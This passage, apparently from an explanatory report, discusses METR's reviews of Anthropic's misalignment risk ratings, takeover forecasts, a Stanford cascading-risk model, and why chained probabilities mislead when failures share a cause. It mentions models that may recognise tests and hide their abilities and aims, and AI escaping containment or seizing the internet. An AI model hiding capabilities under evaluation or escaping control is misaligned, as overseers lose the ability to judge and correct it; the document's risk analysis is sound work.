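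METR's researchers reviewed that rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They called the review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

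The reason for the rating matters more than the rating itself. If the risk is rated low because containment is strong, the rating will probably still hold next year, but if it is rated low because models cannot yet escape, how long it holds depends on how quickly they learn to. Capabilities are growing at nearly twice their earlier rate, so a judgement about the models of July 2026 may not hold for those of 2027.

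METR had found one sign of this by November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning about the pace of progress. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

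Anthropic's rating depends on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its tests would probably reveal severe misalignment. The company acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test could hide both its abilities and its aims, so underestimating how often this happens could undermine both claims.

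These reviews are also limited to whether one company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. They don't estimate the chance of a cascade, such as one in which ten thousand trading agents follow their instructions and all sell on the same false headline.

The best-known forecasts by individuals are about other events too. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will do better, so the figure is not his overall prediction. Amodei's forecast is about a swarm that seizes the internet, and Gartner predicts a national shutdown but gives no probability.

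*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, from Stanford University, comes closer to the subject. It models five catastrophes before 2075, including runaway AI, and follows their effects on 19 indicators such as economic growth and trade. In the model, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, but not from several in quick succession. If the catastrophes interact modestly, three to five of them put humanity on a path towards extinction through economic decline alone.

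Those results follow largely from the inputs. The study defines a high impact as a 50 per cent change in an indicator's growth rate, and it assumes the strength of the interaction instead of measuring it. It reasonably illustrates why simultaneous disasters are worse than separate ones, but it gives no good basis for saying how likely runaway AI is.

The Breakthrough Journal article recommends examining the pathways and the mathematics behind any precise-looking probability of catastrophe. This advice applies to low figures as much as to high ones.

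### Why a chain of probabilities misleads

A common way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to divide it into steps and multiply their probabilities. The numbers below are illustrative, and each is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Ordinary year | Year with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| An agent disrupts a widely used service | 20% | 50% |
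| The failure spreads to other sectors | 20% | 50% |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
| Repairs take more than a week | 20% | 50% |
| All four happen | 0.08% | 6.25% |

In an ordinary year the probability of the whole chain is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2, which is 0.08 per cent, or one in 1,250. But the agent, the monitoring software and the engineers' repair tools might all use the same model, and that model might have a serious flaw. If the flaw raised the probability of each step to 50 per cent, the probability of the whole chain would be 6.25 per cent, or one in 16. That is 78 times the ordinary figure, even though no single step would be more than five times as likely.

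The flaw doesn't have to be common to dominate the risk. If it is present in one year out of ten, the overall risk is

0.1 × 6.25% + 0.9 × 0.08% = about 0.70%

Nine-tenths of that risk comes from the bad years. The average probabilities of the steps are 23, 23, 14 and 23 per cent, and multiplying them gives 0.17 per cent, only a quarter of the true risk. The result is too low even if each average is exactly right, because the steps tend to happen in the same years.

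A chain can also make an event look more likely than it is. An obvious failure at the first step may make operators more alert. If this cut the chance that the safeguards fail from 10 to 2 per cent, the ordinary figure would drop from 0.08 to 0.016 per cent. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely.

A chain also describes only one route to disaster. If there were 20 independent routes, each with a probability of 0.08 per cent, the chance of disaster by at least one of them would be about 1.6 per cent.

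A better estimate would need records of how often the steps fail together. Each time an agent misbehaved, an operator could record whether the monitoring had also failed and whether the repair tools still worked. The operator could also switch off a shared model during a drill and count how many safeguards stopped working.
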